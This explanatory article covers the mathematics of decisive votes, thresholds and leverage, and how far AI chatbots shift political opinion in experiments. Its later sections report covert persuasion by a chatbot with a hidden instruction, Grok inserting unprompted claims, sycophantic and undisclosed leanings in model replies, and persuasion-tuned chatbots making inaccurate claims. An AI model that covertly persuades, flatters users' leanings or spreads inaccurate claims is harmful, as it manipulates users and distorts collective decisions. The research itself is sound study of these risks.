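# When small AI-caused shifts in opinion can decide elections, committee votes and standards

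## What makes a collective decision sensitive to small shifts of opinion?

A collective decision is a choice that a group makes as a body and that binds its members, such as the election of a president, a court's judgment or the adoption of a technical standard. Many groups use a threshold rule, under which the outcome changes only when the count of supporters crosses a fixed line, often half the votes. A small shift of opinion can then reverse the result if it moves support across the line, but otherwise has no effect. Under a gradual rule, each extra supporter changes the result a little, so a small shift has the same modest effect at any level of support.

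People now consult AI chatbots about medical, financial and legal matters as well as their work, and researchers have begun to measure how much these conversations shift opinions. In everyday use the shifts seem to be small. Whether small shifts can decide an outcome depends on how the decision is made in elections, committees, courts, legislatures, regulators and the bodies that set technical standards.

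### One hundred voters and two rules

Suppose 100 residents of a town have $100,000 to spend, and each votes for either a library or a playground. They could divide the money in proportion to the votes, or fund only the project with more votes, tossing a coin if there is a tie. Now suppose two residents switch from the library to the playground, first when the town is split 50–50 and then when the library leads 70–30.

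| Votes (library–playground) | Divided budget: library's part | Single project: winner |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | $50,000 | coin toss |
| 48–52, after two people switch | $48,000 | playground |
| 70–30 | $70,000 | library |
| 68–32, after two people switch | $68,000 | library |

When the budget is divided, the split moves by $2,000 in both towns. When it funds a single project, the playground goes from an even chance to a certain win in the evenly split town, while the library still wins in the other.

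Leverage is the change in the probability of an outcome per one-point shift in support. In the evenly split town, the first resident to switch raises the playground's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so the leverage is 50 percentage points. The second resident to switch adds nothing. At 70–30 the leverage is zero. In real electorates, nobody knows the count in advance, so leverage rises smoothly as the expected vote gets closer, and calculating it requires a probability model of how people will vote.

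A voter is pivotal if their vote determines the outcome, given how everyone else votes. If 100 residents have split evenly, a 101st is pivotal. In the 52–48 vote for the playground, nobody was pivotal, because any one resident could have gone back to the library without changing the winner. But the two residents who switched did change the outcome together, since the vote would have tied without their switch. An influence on many people can therefore decide a vote even when no single voter is pivotal.

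Vote share is one side's percentage of the votes, and the margin is the difference between the two sides' shares. When 1% of voters switch sides, the margin changes by 2 points, so an influence that switches slightly more than 1.5% of voters can overturn a 3-point margin. If 100 residents are split 50–50 between a library and a playground and two library supporters switch, the playground's share rises from 50% to 52%, but the margin goes from 0 to 4 points. A library supporter who stays home changes the margin by one vote, half as much as one who switches.

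Election analysts often speak of swing, which the University of Warwick defines as the average of one party's gain in vote share and the other's loss. A 2-point swing therefore changes the margin between them by 4 points. Poll leads can be misread in the same way, since the margin of error for a lead is about twice the one pollsters quote for a single candidate's support, according to the Pew Research Center.

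### Where the line lies, and what crossing it changes

Some decisions require a supermajority, a level of support above one half, such as two thirds. If the town required two thirds for any project, the library would need 67 of the 100 votes. It would pass at 68–32, but if two more supporters switched sides, it would fail at 66–34. A vote is therefore close when the result is near the threshold the rule sets, even if one side has far more votes than the other. The smallest group whose opposition is enough to stop a proposal is called a blocking minority, and under this rule it would be 34 people.

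The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* describes two thresholds that most EU laws must meet when the member states' ministers vote. At least 55 percent of the states, 15 of 27, must vote in favour, and those states must hold at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Thirteen states can block a law by number alone. A smaller group can block it if it has at least four members that together hold more than 35 percent of the population. An abstention counts as a vote against, so a government that has only enough doubt to abstain can help defeat a proposal.

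Proportional electoral systems give parties seats roughly in line with their votes, much like the divided budget. But many have a legal threshold, the minimum vote share a party needs to win any seats. With a 5 percent threshold, a party that falls from 5.1 to 4.9 percent of the vote goes from about five seats in a 100-seat parliament to none.

Collective decisions also differ in how much changes when a threshold is crossed. *Randomized Experiments from Non-random Selection in U.S. House Elections* (Lee, 2005) compared districts that a party barely won with districts it barely lost between 1946 and 1998. The two groups were alike on the pre-election characteristics Lee checked, as one would expect if chance settles very close races. A bare win raised the party's probability of holding the seat in the next Congress by 40 to 45 percentage points and its next vote share by about 8 points. A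 bare loss cut the candidate's probability of running again by about 43 points. So electorates with practically the same opinions ended up with different representatives, and the difference often outlasted the term.

The jump also depends on how far apart the alternatives are. If the choice were between two nearly identical libraries instead of a library and a playground, it would hardly matter which one won. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2018), in *Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections*, treat the outcome of an election as the winner's position on a scale of political opinion. They call an election stable if a small shift in voters' opinions moves that position by a similarly small amount, and unstable if an arbitrarily small shift can make it jump.

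In Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's model, two parties choose the positions most likely to win, and citizens far from both candidates tend to stay at home. The voters form two equally large camps. The election becomes unstable when Δ² exceeds a² + σ², where Δ is half the distance between the camps' average opinions, σ is the spread of opinion within each camp, and a measures how far a candidate can be from a citizen's views before the citizen loses interest in voting. Past that point the winner comes from one camp or the other, and a slight change in the camps' relative size decides which. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam argue that US presidential elections became unstable in the 1970s, citing the growing share of polarising words in party platforms. This evidence is indirect because it shows how parties wrote, not how any result responded to a shift of votes.

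### Size, closeness and moving together

The chance that a small influence decides a vote depends on how much it shifts opinion, how close the vote is, and whether people shift together.

The population shift measures how much an influence changes the overall vote. It is the share of voters the influence reaches multiplied by its average effect on those voters, in points of vote share. A campaign that reaches 20 percent of voters and moves 5 in every 100 of them from one side to the other produces a population shift of 1 point, enough to turn a result of 50.9–49.1 into 49.9–50.1.

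Even people who use a persuasive chatbot often may never encounter its argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. After five weeks, only a third of that group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested topics to the platform, and by the end the figure was 60 percent. They also paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, so an ordinary user would probably encounter the argument less often. The average effect already includes the 40 percent who never saw the argument, so multiplying it by 60 percent would count reach twice. It still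 has to be multiplied by the share of the electorate that uses such a chatbot.

According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of opinion. That does not mean that 3.9 percent of them changed their vote, because someone who moves from 10 to 14 likes Harris more but will most likely still vote for Trump.

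A vote is close when expected support is near the level needed to win, relative to the forecast's uncertainty. In a system with several stages, a small shift can decide the outcome only if the vote is close at each stage. In US presidential elections, voters choose a winner in each state, and the states' electoral votes then decide the president. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) point out in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* that no single state's result mattered in a lopsided national race like that of 1984. They add that if a national race were close enough for Utah's electoral votes to matter, Utah would almost certainly not be close.

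The last quantity is how closely one person's change of mind is related to the next person's. Independent shifts are unrelated from one voter to the next, so they largely average out. A common shift moves many voters in the same direction because it has one source. Suppose 10,000 people in an electorate of a million are undecided. If each decides by tossing a coin, the two sides will typically differ by about 100 of those votes, or 0.01 percentage points of the whole electorate. If they all hear the same argument, and 60 percent follow it and the rest vote the other way, the difference is 2,000 votes, twenty times as large.

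In *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) calculate that if a million evenly divided voters voted independently, the margin would typically be only a tenth of a percentage point. Large elections usually have much wider margins, which the 2004 paper attributes to swings of opinion across whole regions and countries. The paper compares California with Vermont, which had one thirty-eighth as many voters in 2000. If California were a sum of 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would be about six times as stable as Vermont's, but it is not appreciably more stable.

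Theorists of voting power measure how often a member of a body is pivotal, and they have long distinguished voters who decide independently from voters who are all influenced by a common belief. *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) recommends the Penrose–Banzhaf index for the first case and the Shapley–Shubik index for the second.

### Decisive in hindsight, likely beforehand

An influence was decisive in hindsight if the result would have gone the other way without it. It was likely to be decisive beforehand if the information available before the vote gave it a substantial chance of changing the result. An influence can meet either condition without meeting the other. Suppose an influence moves 1 point of voters in a referendum that every forecast puts at 60–40. If the forecasts are badly wrong and the result is 50.4–49.6, the influence was decisive, though nobody could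 have expected it. The same influence would be far more likely to be decisive in a referendum forecast at 50–50, but it would not have changed the result if the count came out at 54–46.

Someone deciding whether to act needs to estimate the chance of being decisive before the vote. In the standard account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting*, the value of a vote to someone who only wants to change the outcome is the difference in value between the two candidates, multiplied by the probability that the vote is decisive, minus the cost of voting. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi therefore favour forecasts, which reflect what a voter could know at the time.

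Researchers can also analyse a past election by treating the real count as one of many that could have happened. In the 2002 paper, Gelman and colleagues took the actual results of the 2000 presidential election, added random national, regional, state and district swings of realistic size, and repeated this 500 times. Voters in New Mexico, where the race was close, had a much better chance of being decisive than voters in Massachusetts.

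The meaning of "decisive" can be disputed even when the result is known. Berker argues in *How Your Vote Determines a Winner* that no vote in a majority election with several voters is decisive, even when the margin is a single vote, because each ballot on the winning side helps to determine the winner. Despite this objection, we can still say that the result would have been different without a particular influence, but this can be true of several influences at once. If a candidate won by 0.2 points, and a chatbot, a late advertisement and a rainstorm each added 0.3 points to the winner's lead, removing any one of the three would have changed the result.

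### What counts as an AI-caused shift

An AI-caused shift is a change in what someone supports that would not have happened without an AI system's output. This excludes tampering with ballots or counting machines, even when people use AI to do it. There are four kinds of AI-caused shift.

Deliberate persuasion is the most obvious way AI could shift opinion. A campaign, government or company instructs a chatbot to change minds, either openly or, as in the experiment on basic income, without telling the user. Velez and colleagues found a shift of about 1 point from the hidden version and 21 points from one openly persuasive conversation. They also cite an episode in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. They see it as an illustration of the fear that whoever controls a chatbot could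 steer what millions of its users believe. However, the inserted claims were conspicuous, which makes this a poor method of covert persuasion.

An assistant's answers can also lean to one side without anyone intending it. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six language models. They first made each model choose between two opposing answers, then presented the same question as a dilemma from a user who already leaned one way. On public policy, three models' replies followed the user's lean, one model's tended towards its own earlier choice, and two models mostly reached no verdict. Across all topics, 85 percent of the replies that argued against the user's position did not disclose that the model had a position of its own.

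All six models could argue either side at full strength on request, so Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences to training, whether or not the developers intended them. They measured the text, not its effect on readers. But every user of a popular model is exposed to the same lean, so if it influences readers at all, it could cause a common shift in opinion. If a developer builds in the lean on purpose, it counts as deliberate persuasion.

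AI advice to decision-makers reaches far fewer people, but each of them has more influence on the outcome. On a committee of nine, each member holds about 11% of the vote. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) studied individual choices rather than committee votes. The chatbot in its experiment was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it. Even so, the choices of people with different initial leanings moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. If the same happens to committee members who consult the same assistant, their errors may no longer be independent.

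The remaining kind is AI-written submissions to decision-makers, such as comments to a regulator during a public consultation, letters to a legislator, or technical proposals to a standards body. Without any citizen having to change their mind, these shift what the official reading them believes about how many people object to a rule, or how strong the case against it is.

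## How is the chance that a small shift changes the result calculated?

The leverage of a shift depends on how likely each possible vote count is. Voting theorists began with the probability that a single vote decides the result. Summing that probability over all voters gives the leverage of a shift that affects everyone.

### One vote among coin-flippers

In a committee of three that chooses between two options by majority, one member's vote decides the result only if the other two disagree. If each of the others votes by tossing a fair coin, they disagree half the time, so the member's vote has a 1/2 chance of deciding the result. In a committee of nine, a member's vote decides the result when the other eight split 4–4. If those eight also vote by coin toss, 70 of the 256 equally likely ways they can vote are even splits, so the probability is about 27 percent.

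If n voters in a large electorate each choose between two options by tossing a fair coin, the chance that one more voter decides the result is about √(2/(πn)). That is roughly 1 in 1,250 with a million voters and 1 in 4,000 with 10 million. The chance is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so a voter in an electorate 100 times as large still has a tenth of the chance of deciding the result.

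The psychiatrist Lionel Penrose published this reasoning in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed the same measure in 1965. A member's Penrose–Banzhaf index is the probability of being pivotal when every combination of the other members' votes is equally likely, as if each of them voted by tossing a coin. Because of the square root, Penrose concluded that in an international assembly, a nation of 400 million people should have only ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million.

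When voters choose between two options by coin flip, simple majority gives them a higher average chance of deciding the result than any other rule. Gelman and colleagues (2002) prove this by showing that each voter's chance of deciding the result equals twice the probability of being on the winning side, minus one. Simple majority makes the average of that probability as high as possible because the larger side always wins. Rules that group voters into blocs do worse because they magnify small differences, as when a bloc that splits 10–8 casts all 18 of its votes one way.

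The coin-flip model gives very different answers if the coins are even slightly unfair. Among 10 million voters who each support a candidate with a probability of exactly 50 percent, the vote share has a standard deviation of only 0.016 percentage points. If the probability is 50.5 percent instead, a tie is more than 30 standard deviations from the expected result, and the chance that one vote decides the election falls from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 10²²¹.

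The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023), uses this sensitivity to explain why estimates of the chance of deciding an election differ so widely. Banzhaf's assumptions put the chance at roughly 1 in √n, where n is the number of voters, while the philosopher Jason Brennan put it at something like 1 in 10^2,659 for a US presidential election. Both used the same model, which treats each vote as a coin flip, but Banzhaf set the coin at exactly 50 percent and Brennan set it slightly off. Ord points out that events that should never happen under Brennan's version have happened. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had 2,461,708 voters, came down to a single vote in one province.

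### Opinion that swings together

In their 2004 paper, Gelman and colleagues replace the coins with a forecast of the vote share. Their formula for the probability that one vote is decisive is p(0.5)/n, where n is the number of voters and p(0.5) is the forecast's probability density at a vote share of one half. Density is the probability that the result falls in a narrow band, divided by the width of the band. If a party has a 13 percent chance of finishing between 49.5 and 50.5 percent, the density there is about 13, because the band is 0.01 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10,000 voters, the band contains about 100 possible counts, so each, including the tie, has a chance of about 13 in 10,000.

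Coin-flipping is a special case of this formula. The vote share of n coin-flippers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, and the height of that curve at its centre is √(2n/π). Dividing by n gives √(2/(πn)) again. Because the standard deviation shrinks as n grows, the coin-flip model implies that large elections are much closer, in percentage terms, than small ones.

Suppose forecasters expect a party to win 52 percent of the vote, with a standard error of 3 points, whatever the size of the electorate. The forecast's probability density at a 50 percent vote share is 10.6. Dividing that by the number of voters gives the chance that one vote decides the election, which is about 1 in 940 among 10,000 voters and 1 in 940,000 among 10 million. If each voter instead flipped a fair coin, the chances would be about 1 in 125 and 1 in 4,000.

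The two approaches disagree about whether margins shrink as electorates grow, and election results can show which is right. Gelman and colleagues fitted a curve to the state-by-state margins in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. If votes were like independent coin flips, the margin would be proportional to n to the power −0.5, where n is the number of voters, and if size made no difference the exponent would be 0. The best fit was −0.16. They found similarly flat curves for US state legislatures, both houses of Congress, and national elections in Europe from 1950 to 1998. Overall the exponent was about −0.1, so the chance that one vote decides falls almost in proportion to 1/n, and doubling the electorate nearly halves it.

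They also tested whether shared swings of opinion made the square-root rule fail. They took the presidential votes of the 435 congressional districts in each election year, removed the national swing, and shuffled the districts at random into imaginary states. These differed from real states only in lacking shared state, regional and national swings. The best-fitting exponent for the imaginary states was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that the coin-flip model predicts.

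Kirsch's *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond* (2007) models a common influence on voters, such as a church, a powerful group, or one person's influence on the media. Each vote is like a coin flip, and the influence tilts every voter's coin by the same amount, which varies from one proposal to the next. Once the tilt is fixed, the voters decide independently. Without a tilt, the expected gap between yes and no votes grows in proportion to the square root of the population. If the typical tilt is the same in populations of every size, the gap grows in proportion to the population. In an electorate of 10 million, a common tilt affects the margin more than the coin flips do once it typically moves the margin by more than a few hundredths of a percentage point.

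The same formula works with actual forecasts. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) used polls, economic data and past results to estimate that one vote had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a close US presidential election like 1992's. The chance varied about tenfold between states, because a vote must decide its state and that state must also decide the national result.

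Counts of close elections give another way to estimate the chance of a tie. The 2002 paper reports about 20,000 contested elections to the US House of Representatives in a century, none of them tied and about 500 decided by fewer than 1,000 votes. Spreading those 500 evenly over the roughly 2,000 possible margins from −1,000 to +1,000 gives 0.25 elections per margin. A tie should therefore occur about once in 80,000 contests, so a century without one is unsurprising.

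The formula p(0.5)/n still holds when recounts or courts settle a close election, as long as the forecast's uncertainty is wider than the range of results that would be disputed. Gelman and colleagues show this in the 2004 paper by letting a candidate's chance of winning rise gradually across that range, say from 49.5 to 50.5 percent of the vote. Each extra vote within the range raises that chance by less than it would at an exact tie, but it does so at many more possible vote counts, and the two effects cancel out.

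### A floor under the chance

Ord's own method needs no election data, only the number of voters, n, the probability that the underdog wins, p_u, and the assumption that the forecast has a single peak. At least one side of the 50 percent line does not contain the peak, and on that side possible counts never become less likely as they approach 50 percent. That side contains n/2 possible counts with a total probability of at least p_u, so their average probability is at least p_u divided by n/2, or 2p_u/n. A tie is at least as likely as the average count, so the chance that one vote decides is at least 2p_u/n.

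Ord's floor is 1/n if the two candidates have equal chances, 1/(5n) if the underdog has a 10 percent chance, and 1/(50n) if the underdog has a 1 percent chance. For a supermajority rule that requires a share m of the votes, the floor is p_u/(nm), where p_u is the underdog's chance of winning. These figures are cautious. When a party is forecast to win 52 percent, give or take 3 points, the underdog has about a 25 percent chance, so the floor is about 0.5/n, whereas the full calculation gave 10.6/n.

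*Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020), by the philosopher Zach Barnett, uses stronger assumptions to reach a stronger result. Barnett assumes that the underdog has at least a 10 percent chance of winning, and that an upset would be by less than 10 points at least half the time. Such upsets leave the favourite with between 45 and 50 percent of the votes, so the favourite's share has at least a 5 percent chance of falling in that range. The range is 0.05 wide, so the average probability density across it is at least 1. If a tie is at least as likely as any smaller share for the favourite, the chance that one vote decides the election is at least 1/n.

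These floors are of little use in a lopsided race. When Gelman presented Ord's result in a 2024 blog post, *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, a reader objected to the idea of proving a lower bound of 1/n. Gelman replied that 1/n is not a lower bound in California, where 15 to 20 million people vote and the chance of a tied presidential vote is far below 1 in 20 million. Another reader noted that California does not refute Ord's floor, because that floor shrinks with the underdog's chances. If the underdog there had one chance in a million, the floor would be about 1 in 10 trillion, which would still be correct but too small to suggest that a vote has any practical chance of deciding the result.

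The assumption that the forecast has a single peak is more vulnerable. Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, reply to Barnett with cases in which a forecast has two peaks. In one, about 4 percent of voters will do whatever a guru says. The guru favours the leading candidate, who is polling at 52 percent, but may switch, which would leave that candidate with 48 percent. A result near 50 percent is then less likely than one near 48 or 52. A late terrorist attack or a systematic polling error could also produce two peaks. For polling error, they cite the 2016 US polls, which under-represented white voters without college degrees. They argue that such cases are realistic and may be common, but give no figures on how often they occur.

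The guru's case matters for any influence that has one source. Suppose the two results are equally likely and the polls are otherwise accurate to half a point. The density at 50 percent is then only 0.027, so one vote has about a thirty-seventh of the chance that Ord's floor would give it in an even race. An unrelated influence that moved 0.1 percentage points of voters would barely change either candidate's chances, yet the guru's decision almost completely determines who wins. Leverage measures the effect of a small shift in support, so an influence that moves a large bloc needs a separate calculation.

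### From one vote to a shift of the whole electorate

Suppose each voter independently supports candidate A with probability q. Raising q by a tiny amount for one voter raises A's chance of winning by that amount multiplied by the probability that the voter is pivotal, because otherwise the vote doesn't affect the result. Raising q by the same amount for everyone raises A's chance by the sum of these changes. The rate at which A's chance of winning rises with q is therefore the sum of all the voters' pivotal probabilities.

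Mathematicians call this the Margulis–Russo formula, and it holds for any rule under which extra support never hurts. *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics* (2018) gives a short proof by writing out the probability of every combination of votes and differentiating the sum. Kalai and Safra, in *Threshold Phenomena and Influences*, apply the formula to elections and credit Margulis with a 1974 proof that came before Russo's.

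Three voters are enough to check this. If each independently supports candidate A with probability q, A wins with probability 3q² − 2q³. The slope of that formula is 6q(1 − q), or 1.5 when q is one half. Adding the three voters' chances of being pivotal, which are 1/2 each, also gives 1.5. If every voter's probability of supporting A rises from 50 to 51 percent, A's chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51.5 percent. With nine voters, the leverage at an even split is about 2.5.

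A common shift of opinion gives the same sum without requiring independent voters. If an influence raises a candidate's vote share by a small amount s, whatever the share would otherwise have been, the candidate also wins the elections in which their share would have fallen short of half by less than s. The probability of those elections is about p(0.5) × s. Each of the n voters is pivotal with probability p(0.5)/n, so their probabilities add up to p(0.5). The leverage of a common shift is thus p(0.5), the forecast's density at the threshold.

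When votes are correlated, a person's vote can predict the result without being pivotal. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004) distinguishes a voter's influence, which is the probability of being pivotal, from the voter's effect, which is how much the chance of a win differs depending on how that person votes. For example, if three or more people decide by majority and always vote alike, any one vote predicts the outcome perfectly, but nobody is ever pivotal.

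An observer who often persuades a committee but has no vote can never cast the deciding one, yet may have a large effect on the result. The same is true of an AI adviser whose arguments the members follow. It affects the result through the votes it changes, so an estimate has to begin with those votes and the chance that together they are decisive.

### Ten million voters

The answer depends heavily on how uncertain the forecast is. If 10 million voters each chose by coin flip, the standard deviation of one side's count would be about 1,600 votes. A population shift of 0.1 points would give that side 10,000 more votes, which is more than six standard deviations, and its chance of losing would fall from 50 percent to less than one in a billion. Even a shift of 0.01 points, or 1,000 votes, would raise its chance of winning to about 74 percent.

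A more realistic forecast for an even race might have 3 points of shared uncertainty, because something could still move many voters in the same direction. That is slightly less than the typical error of about 3.5 points in the state forecasts that Gelman, King and Boscardin used. The standard deviation is then 300,000 votes, so an extra 10,000 votes, a thirtieth of that, add only about 1.3 percentage points to the chance of winning. The table gives the results for even and uneven races, assuming that the forecast follows a bell curve.

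| Expected vote share | Chance of winning | Added by a 0.1-point shift | Added by a 1-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.3 points | 13 points |
| 49% | 37% | 1.3 points | 13 points |
| 47% | 16% | 0.8 points | 9 points |
| 45% | 5% | 0.3 points | 4 points |
| 40% | 0.04% | 0.005 points | 0.1 points |

In an even race, a campaign that shifted support across the population by 1 point would raise its side's chance of winning from 50 to 63 percent. That is a large gain, but the other side would still have a 37 percent chance. If the campaign's side were expected to get 40 percent of the vote, the same shift would barely change its chance of winning.

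In an even race, leverage is about 40 divided by the uncertainty in points. That is about 8 percentage points of winning chance per point of shift when the uncertainty is 5 points, 13 when it is 3, and 40 when it is 1. The coin-flip model has an uncertainty of 0.016 points, so its leverage is about 2,500, which applies only to tiny shifts because the chance of winning soon reaches 100 percent. In an even race, the model overstates the leverage of a common shift by a factor of about 190 compared with the forecast that has 3 points of uncertainty.

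Better information raises leverage only if the race stays close. Suppose a side expects 48 percent of the vote. With 3 points of uncertainty, its leverage is about 10.6 percentage points of win probability per point of vote share. If polls confirm the 48 percent and cut the uncertainty to 1 point, its leverage falls to about 5.4, and with half a point of uncertainty it is practically zero. If the polls had instead put the side at 50 percent, its leverage would have risen as the uncertainty fell.

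These figures assume that the shift adds to everything else that could move the vote, and that it changes people's votes, not just their opinions of a candidate.

### Why the average leverage is 1

Leverage can reach 2,500 in the coin-flip electorate, but it is almost zero when support differs from 50 percent by more than about a tenth of a point. Averaged over all probabilities of support from 0 to 100 percent, it is exactly 1 percentage point of winning chance per point of support. This is because an option has no chance of winning if nobody supports it and is certain to win if everyone does, so its chance rises by 100 percentage points over the whole range. The average is the same for a simple majority, a two-thirds rule, or any other rule under which a unanimous vote decides the result.

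If a town decided by drawing one ballot at random, a proposed library with 62 percent support would have a 62 percent chance of winning. Each extra point of support would add one point to that chance, so leverage would be 1 at every level of support. Majority rule has the same average leverage but concentrates it near the threshold. With 3 points of shared uncertainty, leverage is above 1 when a side's expected vote share is within about 7 points of the threshold, and below 1 outside that band. Requiring a supermajority moves the band without changing the average.

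Kalai and Lifshitz (2025) set out the mathematics behind this result in *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals*. If each voter independently votes yes with probability q, a voter's pivotal probability is the chance that their vote decides the outcome. By a theorem of Owen, the voter's Shapley–Shubik index is this probability averaged over all values of q from 0 to 1. Together with the Margulis–Russo formula, this implies that the voters' indices add up to 1. The Penrose–Banzhaf index uses only q = 1/2, so it can give a very different picture of who has power.

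In Kalai and Lifshitz's example, a judge decides an election among n voters if the gap between the candidates is smaller than n^(2/3) votes, which is 10,000 votes when there are a million voters. If everyone votes by tossing a fair coin, the gap is typically about 1,000, so the judge nearly always decides and has a Penrose–Banzhaf index close to 1. But the judge has this power only when support is between about 49.5 and 50.5 percent, so the judge's Shapley–Shubik index is only about 0.01. An ordinary voter now has almost no chance of being pivotal in an exactly even race, and is most likely to be pivotal when support is near 49.5 or 50.5 percent. The rule changes who has influence and at what level of support, but not the total influence across all voters and levels of support.

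The average treats every level of support as equally common, but in practice some levels may be more common than others. If parties adjust their programmes until they can win, or if a committee votes only on matters its members dispute, many votes will start near the threshold, and the average leverage over those votes can be far above 1. So although a threshold rule creates no extra influence over the full range of opinion, it may give small shifts a great deal of influence over the decisions people actually vote on.

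### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, applied the same calculation to whether a group reaches the right answer. Suppose one of two options is correct and each member of a group independently chooses it with probability q. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if q is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if q is below one half.

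| Size of group | Majority is right if each member is right 49% of the time | Majority is right if each member is right 51% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| 101 | 42% | 58% |
| 1,001 | 26% | 74% |
| 10,001 | 2% | 98% |

People usually cite Condorcet's jury theorem in favour of democracy, since it shows that a large group can almost always be right even if each member is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. But as in an election, a small shift in each member can change the result. In a group of 10,001 that decides by majority vote, lowering each member's accuracy from 51 to 49 percent turns a group that is almost always right into one that is almost always wrong, though hardly anyone would notice the change in any single member.

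Kalai and Safra describe the theorem as a sharp threshold, meaning the outcome goes from very unlikely to very likely over a narrow range of q. For simple majority, the width of this range is proportional to 1/√n. Among 10 million independent voters, the chance of a correct majority rises from 5 to 95 percent as q increases by 0.05 percentage points.

*Social Indeterminacy* (Kalai, 2004) proves that the theorem extends beyond simple majority to other voting rules exactly when the largest voting power of any individual tends to zero as the group grows. The election with a judge meets this condition because the judge's zone becomes a smaller and smaller part of the full range of opinion.

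All of this depends on the members' errors being independent. Häggström and colleagues give the extreme case in which everyone votes the same way, so a million voters are no more accurate than one. They also describe a milder case that resembles an election with a common swing. Each member is right 51 percent of the time on average, but a shared influence makes the whole group's accuracy vary at random between 2 and 100 percent from one occasion to the next. The members still decide independently, given that accuracy. The majority is then right only about 51 percent of the time, however many members there are, because the group's accuracy falls below one half on almost half of all occasions.

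## How far do AI systems move people's views, in experiments and in ordinary use?

The calculations above assume a shift of a given size. To measure how large a shift an AI system can cause, researchers usually pay people to talk with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, then compare their answers with those of people who saw or discussed something unrelated. Such conversations can move opinion more than campaign advertisements do. But a chatbot that argued its case during eight weeks of everyday use moved opinion far less, and the effect on an electorate also depends on how many people have these conversations without being paid.

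### Paid conversations with a persuasive chatbot

Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot was told to be respectful and factual, and to fit its arguments to each participant's stated preferences. According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), a conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had opposed the candidate moved further than existing supporters. The chatbots were also more persuasive when they discussed policies instead of the candidate's personality, and when they gave specific evidence.

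Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland around those countries' 2025 national elections, and in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. In Massachusetts the shift was at least 10 points on the same scale. Voters had probably thought less about psychedelic drugs than about Trump and Harris, which would make them easier to persuade.

The researchers also sorted the chatbots' messages by 27 rhetorical strategies. Supplying facts was one of the best predictors of success, while emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote worked less well. Most of the facts were correct, but across countries and models, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones.

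Hackenburg and colleagues collected more than 91,000 conversations between 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, on 707 political issues, to find out what makes a model persuasive. Vargiu and Nai report that the shift in people's views grew by about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in a model's computing power. Extra training aimed at persuasion had a larger effect, making models up to 50 percent more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined everything that helped, including personalised messages, they estimated an average shift of 16 points, and 26 points among people who initially disagreed. The same settings made the chatbots less accurate.

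At that rate, adding about 5 points would take a thousandfold increase in computing power. A developer's decision to train a model for persuasion therefore matters more than general improvements in models.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. In August 2025, the researchers recruited 12,988 paid participants through the website Prolific. Some considered whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. Each watched an unrelated video, watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of the policy, or talked with one of four chatbots that argued for it. The others considered whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and the chatbots argued against the increase. The researchers then counted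 how many people took the side that the video or chatbot had argued for.

| Policy | Shift from campaign video | Average shift from chatbots | Range across the four chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuition fees for immigrants | 13.5 points | 20.3 points | 18.8 to 22.4 points |
| Minimum wage | 5.9 points | 13.6 points | 11.7 to 15.9 points |

The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the campaign video with a blank page. The researchers instead used a result of 9.7 points from an earlier experiment, adjusted to 5.9 to match the new participants. In both comparisons, the chatbot also had more time to make its argument. A typical conversation lasted seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant 68.

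In November 2025 Chen and colleagues tested newer models on 6,157 people, with each chatbot arguing against the participant's own view. Across the two studies, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Hackenburg and colleagues had found that telling a model to rely on information worked best of eight strategies. In Chen and colleagues' work, the same instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's GPT models considerably less persuasive.

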